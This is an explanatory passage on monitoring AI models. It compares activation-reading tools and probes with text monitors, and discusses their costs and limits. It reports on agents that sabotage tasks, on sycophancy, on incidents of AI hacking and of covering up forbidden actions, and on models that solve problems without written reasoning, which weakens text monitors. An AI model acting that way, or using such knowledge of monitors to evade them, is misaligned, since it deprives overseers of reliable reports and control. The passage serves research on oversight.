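Asking direct questions does not solve this. The researchers trained some of the describing models to answer questions about an activation, and rewording a question changed these models' scores by about 10%. A question about flattery would also suggest an answer, so an unprompted mention of flattery in a description is somewhat stronger evidence.

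The computation required also limits these tools. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a 400-token reply would take about 200,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The method is therefore better suited to investigating selected cases than to screening every reply.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler readout that uses one linear map per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present it as preliminary. A list of concepts would still be ambiguous about stance, since the word "flattery" could refer to the subject of the conversation or to what the assistant is doing.

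### Monitors in current use

Reading activations is worth the extra complexity only if it works better than a monitor that reads the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on agents that sometimes sabotage their tasks. On steps that both had scored, their probe caught more sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate than every text monitor, for each of three large agents. This is a fairer test than AUROC alone because it uses a threshold that a developer might choose. But sabotage differs from sycophancy, and in the hint experiments the probes' advantage depended heavily on which text monitor they were compared with.

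Text monitors may also become less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of the process that leads to an answer, a text monitor has less evidence to use. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards safety work that can help within about 6 to 18 months.

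Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still help people choose which cases to investigate, since investigators can check a description against the transcript before acting on it. Lindsey justifies this work by citing incidents that include hacking and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such incidents usually leave records, such as commands and changed files, that investigators can compare with the readings. A slanted policy brief may leave no such records, so success with those incidents would be only indirect evidence that the same tools can detect sycophancy or motivated argument.
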